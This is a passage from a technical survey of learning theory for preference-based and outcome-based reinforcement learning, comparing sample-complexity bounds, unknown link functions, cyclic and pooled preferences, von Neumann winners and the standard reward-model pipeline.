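Pressing the better button at one step raises the expected label by Δ, but the label's standard deviation is about H/2, so telling the two buttons apart takes about H²/Δ² trajectories. A learner that cannot tell them apart loses on the order of HΔ per episode. Setting this loss equal to ε gives Δ = ε/H, so telling the buttons apart takes about H⁴/ε² trajectories.

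For per-step rewards, Ren and Xie cite a bound of H³/ε² and attribute the extra factor of H purely to compressing H rewards into one label. The row of buttons suggests that the type of label matters too. Repeating the calculation with other kinds of feedback gives:

| Feedback | Standard deviation of the noise | Trajectories needed |
|---|---|---|
| A reward of 0 or 1 after every step | 1/2 | H²/ε² |
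| The sum of those rewards | √H/2 | H³/ε² |
| One label of 0 or H | H/2 | H⁴/ε² |

Adding up the rewards multiplies the number of trajectories needed by H, because the noise from all the other steps hides the effect of each button. Reducing the sum to 0 or H multiplies it by H again. If the label were the exact return, roughly H trajectories would be enough however small ε is, since each would give one exact equation for the unknown rewards. The bound of H⁴/ε² thus applies to outcomes such as "solved" or "not solved", but a careful numerical rating can be much more informative.

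### When every step must succeed

OPAC assumes the score is a sum over steps. Ren and Xie also consider tasks, such as a proof with H lines, that fail if any step fails. Each step earns 1 or 0, and the outcome is the product of these rewards instead of their sum.

Suppose again that there are two buttons at each step, one of which is right, and that the recorded policy presses them at random. A trajectory succeeds with probability 2^(−H), or about one in a million for 20 steps. All failures look alike, whether the robot pressed one wrong button or twenty. Ren and Xie prove that the expected shortfall of any learner is at least

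¼(1 − n · 2^(1−H)),

where the best policy scores 1. To bring this below 1/8 takes more than 2^(H−2) trajectories, which is about 260,000 for 20 steps and 270 million for 30. With per-step rewards, a single trajectory would be enough, because each reward shows whether the robot pressed the right button.

Comparisons don't help. Two failures have the same score, so the judge chooses between them at random. Since the outcomes in this example contain no noise, a learner could simulate the judge's answer from the two outcomes, so n comparisons give no more information than 2n outcomes.

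Since C_sa is 2 here too, good per-step coverage is not enough for this kind of score. Other non-additive scores can be easier. Ren and Xie extend OPAC to known rules that combine the rewards one step at a time, and prove a polynomial guarantee for it when two coefficients are small. The first measures how much two sets of per-step rewards can differ while producing nearly the same outcomes. The second measures how much of that difference disappears when the learner computes values backwards from the last step. In the button problem, the coefficient for outcomes is at least H · 2^(H−1), which follows from comparing two tasks with opposite right buttons.

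### Exploring with outcomes alone

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that collects its own data and receives one number at the end of each episode. The algorithm also chooses per-step rewards and a value function together, but it is optimistic, favouring candidates with the highest predicted value from the starting state. It penalises candidates that fail to match past outcomes or whose values are inconsistent with their rewards.

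In each round, the algorithm runs H episodes. In the h-th episode, it follows its new policy for h steps and then switches to a fixed reference policy. Varying the switch point lets the algorithm identify which steps caused an error in its predicted outcomes.

The number of episodes needed is at most of order

C_cov d H³/ε²,

where d describes the size of the classes of rewards and values, and C_cov is the coverability of the environment. To define coverability, imagine the dataset that covers all the policies under consideration as evenly as possible. C_cov is the largest per-step coverage ratio that any of them has with respect to this dataset. It is at most n_S n_A when states and actions are finite, and it doesn't depend on the rewards. The bound is about H times that of GOLF, an algorithm that receives a reward at every step.

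This guarantee requires fitting the rewards and values together. A simpler learner would fit the rewards to past outcomes and then explore optimistically as if the fitted rewards were correct. Chen, Jia and colleagues show that such a learner can fail however many episodes it runs, because errors in the fitted rewards can keep it in a region where it never collects the data that would correct them.

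If actions have deterministic results, the learner does not need a reward model. The reward for a step equals the value of the action minus the value of the next state, so the learner can fit a value function by requiring these differences to add up to the outcome. This version is easier to compute and uses one episode per round, but its bound grows as H⁴/ε², with a slightly different coverability term.

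These powers of H are not directly comparable with OPAC's. Chen, Jia and colleagues scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, while Ren and Xie let them range from 0 to H, so an error of ε on the first scale is an error of Hε on the second. The table gives the main results on both scales, omitting coverage, class size and logarithms.

| Data and feedback | Returns from 0 to 1 | Returns from 0 to H |
|---|---|---|
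| Recorded data, reward at every step (lower bound) | H/ε² | H³/ε² |
| Recorded data, one number per episode (upper and lower bounds) | H²/ε² | H⁴/ε² |
| Exploration, reward at every step (upper bound) | H²/ε² | H⁴/ε² |
| Exploration, one number per episode (upper bound) | H³/ε² | H⁵/ε² |

On a common scale, the exploration bound is larger than OPAC's by a factor of H, although it has the smaller power of H as published. In both settings, replacing H rewards with one number adds about one factor of H. For exploration, this factor comes from comparing two upper bounds, so a better algorithm might reduce it.

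### Two steps that cancel out

Even when an episode's score is the sum of its per-step rewards, learning from the total alone can take exponentially more episodes than learning from the reward at each step. Chen, Jia and colleagues construct a family of problems with only two steps and known transitions, in which each reward is a fixed curve applied to a linear function of d features. About d²/ε² episodes are enough to get within ε of the best policy if the learner sees the reward at each step. If it sees only the total, any algorithm that gets within 0.1 of the best with probability at least ¾ needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with d.

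The proof shows that learning from the total is as hard as a known bandit problem in which the payoff is zero for almost every action. A simple example shows how totals can hide so much. Suppose the learner picks a direction in d-dimensional space, and let x be the cosine of the angle between it and a hidden best direction. Ignoring constants, let the rewards be:

- x + max(0, x − ½) at the first step
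- −x at the second step

Each reward changes steadily with x, so the learner can use either one to find the best direction. When the two are added, the x terms cancel and leave max(0, x − ½), which is zero unless the learner's direction is within 60 degrees of the best one. With 100 dimensions, fewer than one direction in a million is that close, so the learner almost always sees a total of zero, and a judge who compares two episodes with that total picks one at random.

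This result is consistent with the exploration guarantee, because C_cov is very large when no dataset can evenly cover the exponentially many directions. Guarantees based on the structure of the rewards, such as bounds that use the eluder dimension of each step's rewards, do fail. Even when a few features describe each step, whole episodes can be hard to learn from.

### A choice in place of a number

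To handle preferences, both papers replace the squared error between predicted and observed outcomes with the logistic loss for comparisons. Chen, Jia and colleagues have the judge compare each episode with one from the reference policy, and they measure the optimistic value relative to that policy's estimated value. The resulting bounds have the same form as before, except for constants that depend on the preference model and can be far larger than everything else in them.

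Ren and Xie write the preference probability as σ(γ × difference in returns), where γ measures how sensitive the judge is. Their bound on the number of trajectories is then multiplied by 1 + 2κ/γ², where κ covers score differences up to γH. For γ = 1, this gives:

| Steps H | Multiplier for preferences |
|---|---|
| 3 | 45 |
| 5 | 300 |
| 10 | 44,000 |
| 20 | 970 million |

For ten-step episodes, receiving one numerical reward per episode instead of one per step increases the sample complexity by a factor of 10, while receiving a choice between episodes instead of a number increases it by a factor of 44,000.

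A less sensitive judge does not solve the problem. With γ = 1/H, κ is only 5.1 for any number of steps, but the multiplier is about 10H² and the bound grows as H⁶/ε². Some of this is probably slack in the analysis. OPAC weights the preference loss and the consistency of the values equally, so the bound multiplies terms that separate weights should allow it to add.

Other guarantees contain similar constants. Wang and colleagues' bound on the number of labels grows as κ², so for trajectory scores between 0 and H it grows roughly as e^(2H). RTPQ's regret bound also contains κ. Chen, Jia and colleagues leave out a constant that depends on the judge's sensitivity, which in their scaling equals the full range of the scores.

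These are worst cases, and a comparison can sometimes be more informative than a number. In the row of buttons from the additive problem, any two trajectories have nearly equal scores when Δ is small, so the judge's choices are close to even and carry the most information. When γ = 1, about H²/ε² comparisons are enough, whereas H⁴/ε² labels are needed if each label is either 0 or H. When γ = 1/H, the number of comparisons also rises to H⁴/ε².

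### Distant opponents

The number of comparisons needed does grow exponentially with the score gap when the learner can only compare good options with bad ones. Suppose response A has a score of 10, B has 9 and a poor response R has 0. The judge prefers R to A about once in 22,000 comparisons, and R to B about once in 8,100. The table shows how much data it takes to estimate the gap between A and B with a standard error of half a point.

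| Data | Amount needed |
|---|---|
| Numerical ratings with a standard deviation of 1 | 8 of each response |
| Comparisons of A with B | 20 |
| Comparisons of A with R and of B with R | 120,000 of each |

If the recorded data contain 1,000 comparisons of each response with R, there is an 84% chance that R never wins, in which case the data cannot show whether A or B is better. Coverage in the usual sense is still good, since both responses appear equally often. An offline guarantee must therefore include κ if its only other terms are coverage, the number of features and the number of comparisons.

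A learner that chooses its own comparisons can compare options whose scores are closer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, use this to obtain the first bound for online RLHF that is polynomial in the range of the scores, R_max. They consider a language model that gives one response to each prompt. Many existing methods compare a response from the current policy with one from the initial model. As the policy improves, its response wins almost every time, so the comparisons provide little information about how to improve it further.

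Their algorithm, SE-POPO, works in stages:

1. Fix an opponent, which in the first stage is the initial model.
2. In each of T rounds, have the judge compare a response from the current policy with one from the opponent. Update the policy on all the answers in the stage, with a bonus for policies that could plausibly win often against this opponent.
3. Make the policy from this stage the next opponent, and repeat for about R_max stages.

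The bonus is based on the probability of winning rather than the score, so the learner doesn't have to measure large score gaps precisely. The proof then converts win probabilities back into scores. If a response scores at most 1 point more than the opponent's, the gap between its score and the best response's is at most 20R_max times the gap between their win probabilities. An exponential factor appears only when the response outscores the opponent's by more than 1 point.

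The learner therefore only needs to find a better opponent in the early stages. If the initial model scores 0 and the best response scores 10, a response that scores 3 already wins 95% of the time. A learner whose win rate is within five percentage points of the maximum may still be far from the best response, but it has clearly improved on the initial model. In the next stage the opponent scores 3, so a response that scores 3 wins only half the time.

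The number of samples needed is at most of order dR_max⁷/ε², up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants, R_max⁷ is smaller than e^(R_max) only when R_max exceeds about 21. At that range, the worst response beats the best about once in two billion comparisons. For a range of 10, R_max⁷ is ten million and e^(R_max) is about 22,000. The theorem shows that exponential growth is avoidable in this setting, but it does not guarantee fewer labels at ordinary score ranges.

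It also requires that the Bradley–Terry model holds, that the candidate reward functions include the true one, and that the initial model gives the best responses a reasonable probability. The last requirement is mild because the theorem measures it on a logarithmic scale, where a one-in-a-million response counts as about 14.

A more restrictive condition is that the preference probability be linear in d known features of the pair of responses. If the score is linear instead, the logistic curve makes the probability nonlinear. Chen, Chen and colleagues extend the result to nonlinear preferences by replacing d with a general measure of complexity. In the analysis of PbOP, the bound on a similar measure grows as κ² for logistic preferences, so an exponential factor could return through the measure that replaces d.

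The SE-POPO experiments support the explanation more clearly than they show that the algorithm is better. In a test with a standard training method, one version drew both responses from the current policy, and the other drew one from the current policy and one from the initial model. After two rounds, both versions beat the initial model about 87% of the time, but the average reward was −3.35 for the first version and −4.09 for the second. On held-out prompts, SE-POPO won 73.3% of comparisons, against 73.0% for the best existing exploration method. A reward model judged the responses in all of these tests.

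Chen, Chen and colleagues leave the question open for longer tasks. When a task has several steps and random events, the learner can choose policies but not trajectories, so it cannot always arrange a close comparison. For example, a robot may need two dry crossings of the rug to compare, but it will sometimes spill during one of them.

### Later bounds

More recent work has not closed this gap. Jia (2026), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, treats each token of a response as a step and proves a regret upper bound of order κdH^(3/2)√T and a lower bound of order dH√T. When each response has a single score, the upper bound is κd√T and the lower bound is d√T. Neither lower bound contains κ, so Jia's description of the upper bounds as nearly optimal ignores that factor. The results therefore leave open whether a wide range of scores must increase the regret of every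 algorithm.

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) builds on SE-POPO's bonus and makes it larger for pairs of responses unlike those already compared. It bounds regret in win probability, which avoids converting win rates into scores, but the confidence width in its theory still grows exponentially with the range of the scores.

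Numerical rewards and comparisons seem to lead to more similar regret when the objective penalizes moving away from a reference policy. For one-step problems of this kind, *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) proves regret bounds of the same order for both types of feedback, and these bounds grow only logarithmically with the number of rounds. Both bounds contain a factor exponential in η, which here sets the strength of the penalty, not the range of the scores.

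*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) gives a lower bound for policies trained on a limited budget of comparisons. The bound depends on the judge's noise relative to the variation in true rewards. Learning over several steps is a different problem, and the bound does not show that κ is necessary there.

### Which versions of "no harder" hold

Wang and colleagues' claim is correct for the number of episodes if the link function is known and comparisons are measured against a single numerical reward per episode. It does not extend to the number of labels, which may grow exponentially with the range of the scores.

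Learning from preferences is generally harder than learning from a reward at every step. If the score is a sum over steps, the data cover good behaviour and the range of scores is fixed, the number of trajectories needed still grows as 1/ε², and using preferences mainly increases it by a modest power of H. The increase can be exponential when success requires every step to succeed or when rewards at different steps can cancel, even if the judge gives exact numbers instead of preferences.

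The number of extra comparisons that a wide score range requires depends on who chooses the comparisons. When the comparisons are already recorded and pit items against opponents with very different scores, the extra comparisons are unavoidable. In one-step problems, a learner that picks its own opponents can reduce their number to a polynomial in the score range, under the conditions of SE-POPO. None of these bounds settles whether the same is possible for trajectories.

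## When no single score or known link explains the choices

Nearly all the guarantees so far assume that the link function is known, that the judge's choices depend on a latent score, and that all labelers share this score. When one of these assumptions fails, the learner may only need more data, or it may settle on the wrong policy no matter how much data it has.

### An unknown link

Suppose policy A always scores 1, while policy B scores 3 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. B has the higher expected score, 1.2. Under the logistic link, B wins 0.4 × σ(2) + 0.6 × σ(−1), or about 51%, of single comparisons with A. Multiplying all the scores by 4 changes the judge's choices in the same way as making the judge four times as sensitive. B is still the better policy, but it wins only 41% of comparisons, because the judge now picks the higher score almost every time and B outscores A only 40%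 of the time.

A learner that counts wins therefore has to know how sensitive the judge is. A learner that fits scores can be wrong about sensitivity, because the mistake only rescales all the scores by the same factor, but it still has to know the shape of the link. Wang and colleagues prove that if the link is unknown, even perfect knowledge of the preference probabilities may not determine the best policy.

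The ranking of the two policies can depend on the link. With the original scores and the logistic link, the judge prefers the top outcome to the middle one 88% of the time, the middle to the bottom 73% of the time, and the top to the bottom 95% of the time. Scores of 2.4, 1 and 0 would fit the same answers if the link were another rising curve that passed through 73% at a gap of 1, 88% at a gap of 1.4 and 95% at a gap of 2.4. Policy B would then be worth 0.4 × 2.4 = 0.96, so A would be better. If the link is unknown, the answers show only that the upper gap is larger than the lower one. This would be enough to choose B if it had at least an even chance of the top outcome, but its chance is only 40%.

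In an example from Wang and colleagues, the first of three outcomes beats the second 70% of the time, the second beats the third 80% of the time, and the first beats the third 90.3% of the time. A logistic link fits these probabilities with scores of 0.85, 0 and −1.39, and a link made of straight segments fits them with 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Consider an action that leads to the first outcome with probability 0.61 and to the third otherwise. It is worse than getting the second outcome for certain under the logistic link, but better under the straight-segment link. (The published proof swaps the two probabilities, which makes the certain outcome better under both.) The two links rank these options differently only when the probability of the first outcome is between 0.60 and 0.62, so a wrong choice makes little difference here. Links with less similar shapes give different rankings over a wider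 range.

A second lemma shows that knowing the link doesn't help if the link is flat and κ is therefore infinite. A perfectly consistent judge has such a link and reveals only the order of the outcomes.

### Following the sign of the difference

Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, avoid the link by asking only which of two policies is better, not by how much. They assume that the link is smooth, rising and symmetric, with a positive slope at zero. Their algorithm adjusts the parameters θ of a policy, such as the weights of a neural network, by repeating four steps:

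1. Add a small random vector μv to θ to get a slightly different policy. Here v is a random direction and μ sets the distance.
2. Run both policies to collect N pairs of batches, each pair with D trajectories from either policy.
3. For each pair, ask the judge which batch has the higher average score.
4. If the majority of answers favour the new policy, move θ a short way along v. Otherwise, move it the opposite way.

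For small μ, the expected score changes by about μ times its slope in the direction v. A vote for the new policy therefore suggests that the score increases along v, and a vote against it suggests that the score increases along −v. Averaged over many random directions, the steps follow the gradient, the direction of steepest increase.

All this depends on the majority favouring the policy with the higher expected score, so the judge has to compare batches of trajectories. If the sensitive judge from the earlier example compares single trajectories, most votes go to A, and collecting more votes makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer. If the judge compares the average of two trajectories from each policy, B wins 59% of the time. As the batches grow, B's win rate approaches σ(4 × 0.2), or 69%.

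The algorithm does not contradict the result of Wang and colleagues because that result concerns comparisons of single outcomes, while the algorithm uses comparisons of batches. A judge who compares batch averages does the averaging that the learner cannot do without knowing the link. But Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not accurately combine the returns of a large batch.

They describe the remaining difficulty with a threshold ε_D. If the expected scores of two policies differ by more than ε_D, the judge's answers about batches of D trajectories favour the better policy by a clear margin. For scores between 0 and H, the threshold is at most of order H/√D. With single trajectories it can be large. In one example, a policy that mostly gambles on a score of 5 can be better on average than a guaranteed score of 1 by up to 0.375 and still lose most comparisons, even when the judge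 is perfectly consistent. With the logistic link, this gap is at most 0.277. If the link is a straight line over the whole range of scores, the threshold is zero, because averaging the win probabilities is then equivalent to averaging the scores. A sharper judge votes more decisively between nearly equal batches, but its link is also further from a straight line.

After T rounds with a policy that has p parameters, the average length of the gradient is at most of order

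√p · (√(H/T) + 1/(√σ′(0) · N^(1/4)) + √ε_D),

up to logarithmic factors, if μ is well chosen. If μ is too small, the judge cannot tell the two policies apart, and if it is too large, the comparison says little about the slope at θ. The best value depends on the unknown link, although Zhang and Ying also give a rule that doesn't require it.

The bound contains the slope of the link at zero instead of κ, so it doesn't grow exponentially with the range of the scores, but it shrinks slowly as data is added. Halving all three terms takes 4 times as many rounds, 16 times as many batch pairs per round and, by the bound on ε_D, batches 16 times as large. In total, that is 64 times as many labels and 1,024 times as many trajectories.

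A small gradient also guarantees much less than low regret does. It means the policy is near a stationary point, where small changes to the parameters barely change the expected score, but such a policy can be far from the best. If the robot with the cup crosses the rug in 99.9% of episodes, a small change to its parameters typically has almost no effect on its route, so the gradient is close to zero even though the floor route is better. Zhang and Ying note that extra conditions on the shape of the expected score would guarantee the best policy, but that these conditions usually fail for neural networks.

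Their main experiments used two simulated robots and a program as the judge, which followed either the logistic link or a straight line cut off at 0 and 1. The table shows the average return after training for three methods. ZPG, an earlier algorithm by Zhang and Ying, assumes the logistic link and inverts it to estimate the size of each difference. The evolution strategy keeps whichever of two policies the judge prefers and needs no link.

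| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic judge | HalfCheetah, straight-line judge | Hopper, logistic judge | Hopper, straight-line judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |

When the judge's link changed from logistic to a straight line, ZPG lost 388 and 248 points in the two tasks, while Sign-SZPO lost about 50 in each. Zhang and Ying attribute ZPG's losses to the wrong link. That probably doesn't explain all of the loss, because the evolution strategy lost over 400 points on Hopper without assuming any link. The straight-line judge was also less sensitive to small differences than the logistic one, which would make learning harder for every method.

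These experiments used one comparison of two trajectories per update, so they did not test the large batches that the theorem calls for. Zhang and Ying argue that one comparison was enough because the robots' movements are mostly deterministic, so the returns vary little and a large N is unnecessary, and because the rewards are regular enough to keep ε_D small even for single trajectories. The published version presents the experiments as a proof of concept, not as validation with human judges.

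### Learning the link from the comparisons

Many links fit the same answers when there are only three outcomes, but comparisons among many outcomes can reveal the link itself. Suppose that A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C equally often. Whatever the link is, the two score gaps must be equal, so the gap between A and C is twice as large. A's win rate against C then gives the link's value at the doubled gap. If the link is logistic, that rate is 88%, and any other rate rules the logistic link out. Repeating this with smaller and smaller gaps traces the whole curve, except for its scale.

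Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, proves a general result of this kind for one-step problems such as choosing a response to a prompt. The target is the policy with the highest expected score among policies within a fixed distance of a reference policy. Because the distance is fixed, doubling every score leaves the target unchanged, so the scale of the scores does not matter. If the comparisons include a rich enough range of score gaps and the target belongs to the learner's class of policies, the judge's choices determine the target even when the link is unknown.

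The idea comes from econometrics, where researchers have long estimated people's preferences without assuming a particular curve. In one of Kallus's methods, the learner works out, for each candidate policy, the scores that would make it the target, then finds the rising curve that best explains the judge's choices from those scores. It selects the policy with the highest likelihood. Kallus proves that this method converges to the target, but not how fast. There are also convergence rates for a second method, which estimates the curve by regression and then plugs it into the likelihood.

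Kallus's method requires less of the judge than Zhang and Ying's, since the judge never has to average a batch. But it assumes that the same link holds for every prompt and every pair of responses, and its guarantee does not cover tasks with several steps.

### Choices that no score can fit

A different link cannot help if no score explains the choices. Pukdee and colleagues give an exact condition for the Bradley–Terry model to fit. There must be a positive number h(y) for each response y to a given prompt such that, for every pair that appears in the data,

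(how often y beats y′) / (how often y′ beats y) = h(y)/h(y′).

The score is then log h(y), so the odds around any loop must multiply to 1. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. The odds at each step are 7 to 3, and their product is (7/3)³, or about 12.7, so the Bradley–Terry model cannot fit. Nor can any model with a rising, symmetric link, because A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A.

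Choices can fail the test without containing a cycle. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and A beats C 75% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model is wrong here, since it requires A to beat C about 84% of the time. But the order is consistent, and a flatter link would explain the choices.

Drawing preferred and rejected responses independently from two separate distributions ensures that the model fits. Pukdee and colleagues show that a response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among preferred responses to its frequency among rejected ones. A response that makes up 40% of the preferred responses and 10% of the rejected ones has a score of log 4, or about 1.4. Developers can arrange this by generating good responses with one program and bad ones with another. The model then fits perfectly, but the score measures only which program was more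 likely to produce the response, which may not reflect its quality.

When the model doesn't fit, maximum likelihood still returns scores. Pukdee and colleagues prove that these scores minimise the average mismatch between predicted and true preference probabilities, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence and weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. The fit is therefore the closest Bradley–Terry model to the real preferences by this measure, but which model is closest depends on how the pairs were chosen.

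The table shows the scores that result from the 70% cycle with unlimited data.

| Pairs in the data | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% A–B, 10% each of the others | 0.34 | −0.34 | 0 |
| 80% B–C, 10% each of the others | 0 | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| 80% C–A, 10% each of the others | −0.34 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Equal shares | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The judge is the same in every row, but each option ranks first in one row. In the first row, the fitted scores predict that A beats C 58% of the time, although C beats A 70% of the time. This pair is rare in the data, so it has less influence on the fit than the other pairs.

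More labels do not correct the error, because they only narrow the confidence interval around 0.34, a value that correctly describes the dataset but not the judge. Pessimism doesn't help either, because its penalty covers only errors from having too little data. A learner that chooses its own comparisons also determines their weights in the fit, so two algorithms can learn different scores for the same judge.

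A judge can have cyclic preferences without being careless. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge who compares robots on position, speed and stability and prefers whichever is better on at least two of the three. Suppose robot A ranks first, second and third on these criteria, B ranks second, third and first, and C ranks third, first and second. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Wang and colleagues cite experiments from 1969 in which the psychologist Amos Tversky found cycles in people's choices.

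However, preferences between policies can form a cycle even when every trajectory has a score. Take policies A and B from the start of this section and add a policy C that scores 2 with probability 0.55 and −1 otherwise. The sensitive judge prefers A to B 59% of the time, B to C 66% of the time and C to A 54% of the time. This judge follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly for every pair of trajectories. The cycle appears only because the win rates average over lucky and unlucky trajectories. A learner that fits scores to the trajectories and then averages them for each policy would still correctly choose B.

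### Several judges in one dataset

Preference datasets usually combine the answers of many people. Whether this breaks the model depends on how the people differ.

Suppose first that people share the same scores but some choose more consistently than others. If half of them have the usual logistic link and the other half are four times as sensitive, they choose the higher-scored option 86% of the time on average when the score gap is 1, and 94% when it is 2. A logistic curve that gives 86% at a gap of 1 would give 97% at a gap of 2. The pooled link is therefore not logistic, but the pooled choice probabilities still depend only on the score gap and rise with it, so the methods for unknown links apply. They also apply if each person's taste adds random noise to a common score, as long as the noise has the same distribution for every pair.

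Differences in what people value are harder to handle. Suppose half the judges score A 3 points above both B and C, and the other half score both A and B 3 points above C. Together they prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. From these rates, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that they prefer A to C 88% of the time, but the true figure is 95% because all the judges score A 3 points above C.

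With three groups of judges, the pooled preferences can even be cyclic. Suppose one third of the judges score A, B and C at 2, 0 and −2, another third give those scores to B, C and A, and the rest give them to C, A and B. Each judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, but in the pooled data A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 59% of the time. Colaço Carr and colleagues identify this as Condorcet's paradox, a long-known problem of majority voting.

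Even when there are only two options, and so no cycle, the pooled score is not the average of the individual scores. If 60% of judges prefer A by 3 points and 40% prefer B by 6, A wins 57% of comparisons and its fitted score is 0.29 higher. On average, however, the judges score B higher by 0.6. Once a judge is almost certain, a stronger preference adds almost nothing to the win rate, so the pooled data underweight the minority's larger loss. (The average makes sense only if different people's points are comparable.)

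If the dataset records who gave each answer, the learner can estimate separate scores for each person or group. This makes the disagreement visible but takes more labels, and someone still has to decide how to weigh one person's scores against another's.

### A policy that no other policy beats

When no score exists, there is no expected score to maximise, so the learner needs another goal. Many theorists use the von Neumann winner, a policy that wins at least half its comparisons on average against every other policy. Formally, it is the policy π that achieves

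max over π, min over π′ of P(a trajectory of π beats a trajectory of π′).

This describes a game in which two players each choose a policy and the judge decides who wins. If both choose the von Neumann winner, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. A von Neumann winner always exists if policies may choose at random. In the 70% cycle, it picks A, B and C with probability ⅓ each, since this mixture wins (50% + 70% + 30%)/3 = 50% of comparisons against any of them. The von Neumann winner does not depend on how often each pair appears in the data, as long as the learner can estimate every preference probability.

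Social choice theorists call this idea maximal lotteries. Wang and colleagues cite a result that it is the only solution that is consistent in two ways. Roughly, if two groups of voters would each choose the same lottery, the combined group chooses it too, and adding near-copies of an option does not change the chances of the others. However, it does not protect minorities. In the example where judges split 60% to 40%, it always chooses A.

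If a latent score exists and the environment is deterministic, the von Neumann winner is also the policy with the highest score. When outcomes are random, it may not have the highest expected score. Of A and B from the start of this section, B has the higher expected score for both judges, but the von Neumann winner is B for the original judge and A for the sensitive one. Zhang and Ying object to the von Neumann winner as a goal for this reason. They argue that ignoring the score can lower performance, and that existing work doesn't quantify the loss.

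Wang and colleagues find the von Neumann winner by having two copies of a learning algorithm play against each other. If the judge looks only at the final states, such as how clean a kitchen is at the end, each copy runs one episode and the judge picks a winner. One copy receives a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0. Because the opponent keeps changing, each copy has to be an algorithm that can cope with rewards that change from one episode to the next. For finite states and actions, the number of episodes needed is at most of order

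n_S² n_A H³/ε²,

and every episode pair needs a label. Here ε means that no opponent wins more than a share ½ + ε/2 of comparisons.

The bound has no factor of κ because the algorithm never converts the judge's answers into score gaps. This helps when scores cover a wide range, but the judge has to answer throughout training. With 100 states, 10 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, the bound is ten billion, ignoring constants. For linear Markov decision processes, the corresponding bound is d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷, which is 10²⁸ for ten features, ten steps and the same ε. Wang and colleagues also cover preferences that depend on the whole trajectory, by keeping a set of plausible transition and preference models. The number of episodes then grows as 1/ε² and with the complexity of the two model classes. PbOP has the same goal, since it compares policies by their win rates.

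More recent work makes the problem easier to compute. Colaço Carr and colleagues consider judges who compare single state-action pairs, and they average these preferences over an endless run instead of an episode. They prove that some policy based only on the current state does as well as any policy with memory, and that a linear program with n_S n_A + n_S + 1 variables finds it. An ordinary approach would have to consider all n_A^(n_S) deterministic policies. The result requires every policy to eventually settle into a single pattern of visits, whatever the starting state.

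For larger problems, they propose an iterative algorithm in which the best opponent's advantage shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of iterations. The algorithm takes the preference probabilities as given, so K is not the number of labels. The restriction to single state-action pairs also excludes judges who care how the parts of a trajectory fit together, such as the one who wants the robot to leave by the door it entered.

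Colaço Carr and colleagues tested two versions of the algorithm on 13 simulated control tasks, two of them with cyclic preferences. They conclude that both versions learn significantly more efficiently than an earlier self-play method, because each version's confidence interval was above or overlapped the earlier method's in 12 tasks. Overlapping intervals do not show that one method is better, so this count alone does not establish their conclusion.

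Guarantees that count labels exist for one-step problems. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, replace the difference between two scores with an expression that can represent cycles:

P(y beats y′) = σ(φ(y)ᵀ Θ φ(y′)).

Θ is an unknown d × d matrix whose transpose is −Θ, so the probabilities that y beats y′ and that y′ beats y add up to 1. Two features are enough to produce the 70% cycle. If A, B and C are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, their coordinates are the features, and the two non-zero entries of Θ are 0.98 and −0.98, then each option beats the next one around the circle 70% of the time.

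The learner estimates Θ, computes the equilibrium of the estimated game and plays it. The objective includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which makes the advantage an opponent can gain shrink with the square of the estimation error. The regret is at most of order κd⁴(log T)² for a fixed penalty, or √κ d²√T log T without one. Both bounds require that the features vary enough in every direction. They also count only one of the two policies the learner runs in each round, so they are not directly comparable with the regret R_T used for LPbRL. A second method, which explores first and then commits to one policy, has a guarantee that covers both policies run in each round.

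This model drops the single-score assumption but keeps the known link, so κ appears again. A learner with the wrong link would estimate Θ wrongly and so might choose the wrong mixture of options.

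## How this differs from the standard reward-model pipeline

If a single score and a logistic link explain the judge's choices, the usual pipeline (collect comparisons, fit a reward model, train a policy on it) estimates the same quantity as LPbRL or REGIME. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes preference-based reinforcement learning as learning from an unknown "scoring" function and equates this function with the reward model. Both approaches usually maximise the same logistic likelihood, so a reward model's output estimates the latent score up to an additive constant. With language models, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt because judges compare only responses to the same prompt. Developers often set the constant by shifting the outputs to average zero.

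The approaches differ in how they obtain this estimate and what they do with it.

| | Methods with guarantees | Usual pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| What receives a score | A whole trajectory or each step, usually through known features | A complete response, or each step in robot tasks, through a neural network |
| Which pairs the judge sees | The most informative pairs, or recorded pairs that meet a coverage condition | Pairs sampled from the current or starting policy, or an existing dataset |
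| Uncertainty about the score | Helps to decide which policy to run or choose | Usually discarded after fitting |
| Measure of success | Regret, or the final policy's shortfall in true score | Accuracy on held-out choices, then ratings of the trained policy |

Whether the score applies to a single step or a whole trajectory matters less for language models than for robots. A reward model that scores the complete response can represent a judge's preferences about how the parts of the response fit together, which the summed per-step rewards of Christiano and colleagues generally cannot do.

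Developers can also choose who answers each question. Liu and colleagues describe methods that choose the annotator and the pair together, using a model in which annotators differ in their sensitivity to score gaps. The most consistent annotator is not always the best choice. When two responses have equal scores, an annotator who is twice as sensitive as another provides four times as much information per answer. When the scores differ by 5, the more sensitive annotator provides only about 1/37 as much as the other, because their choice is almost certain.

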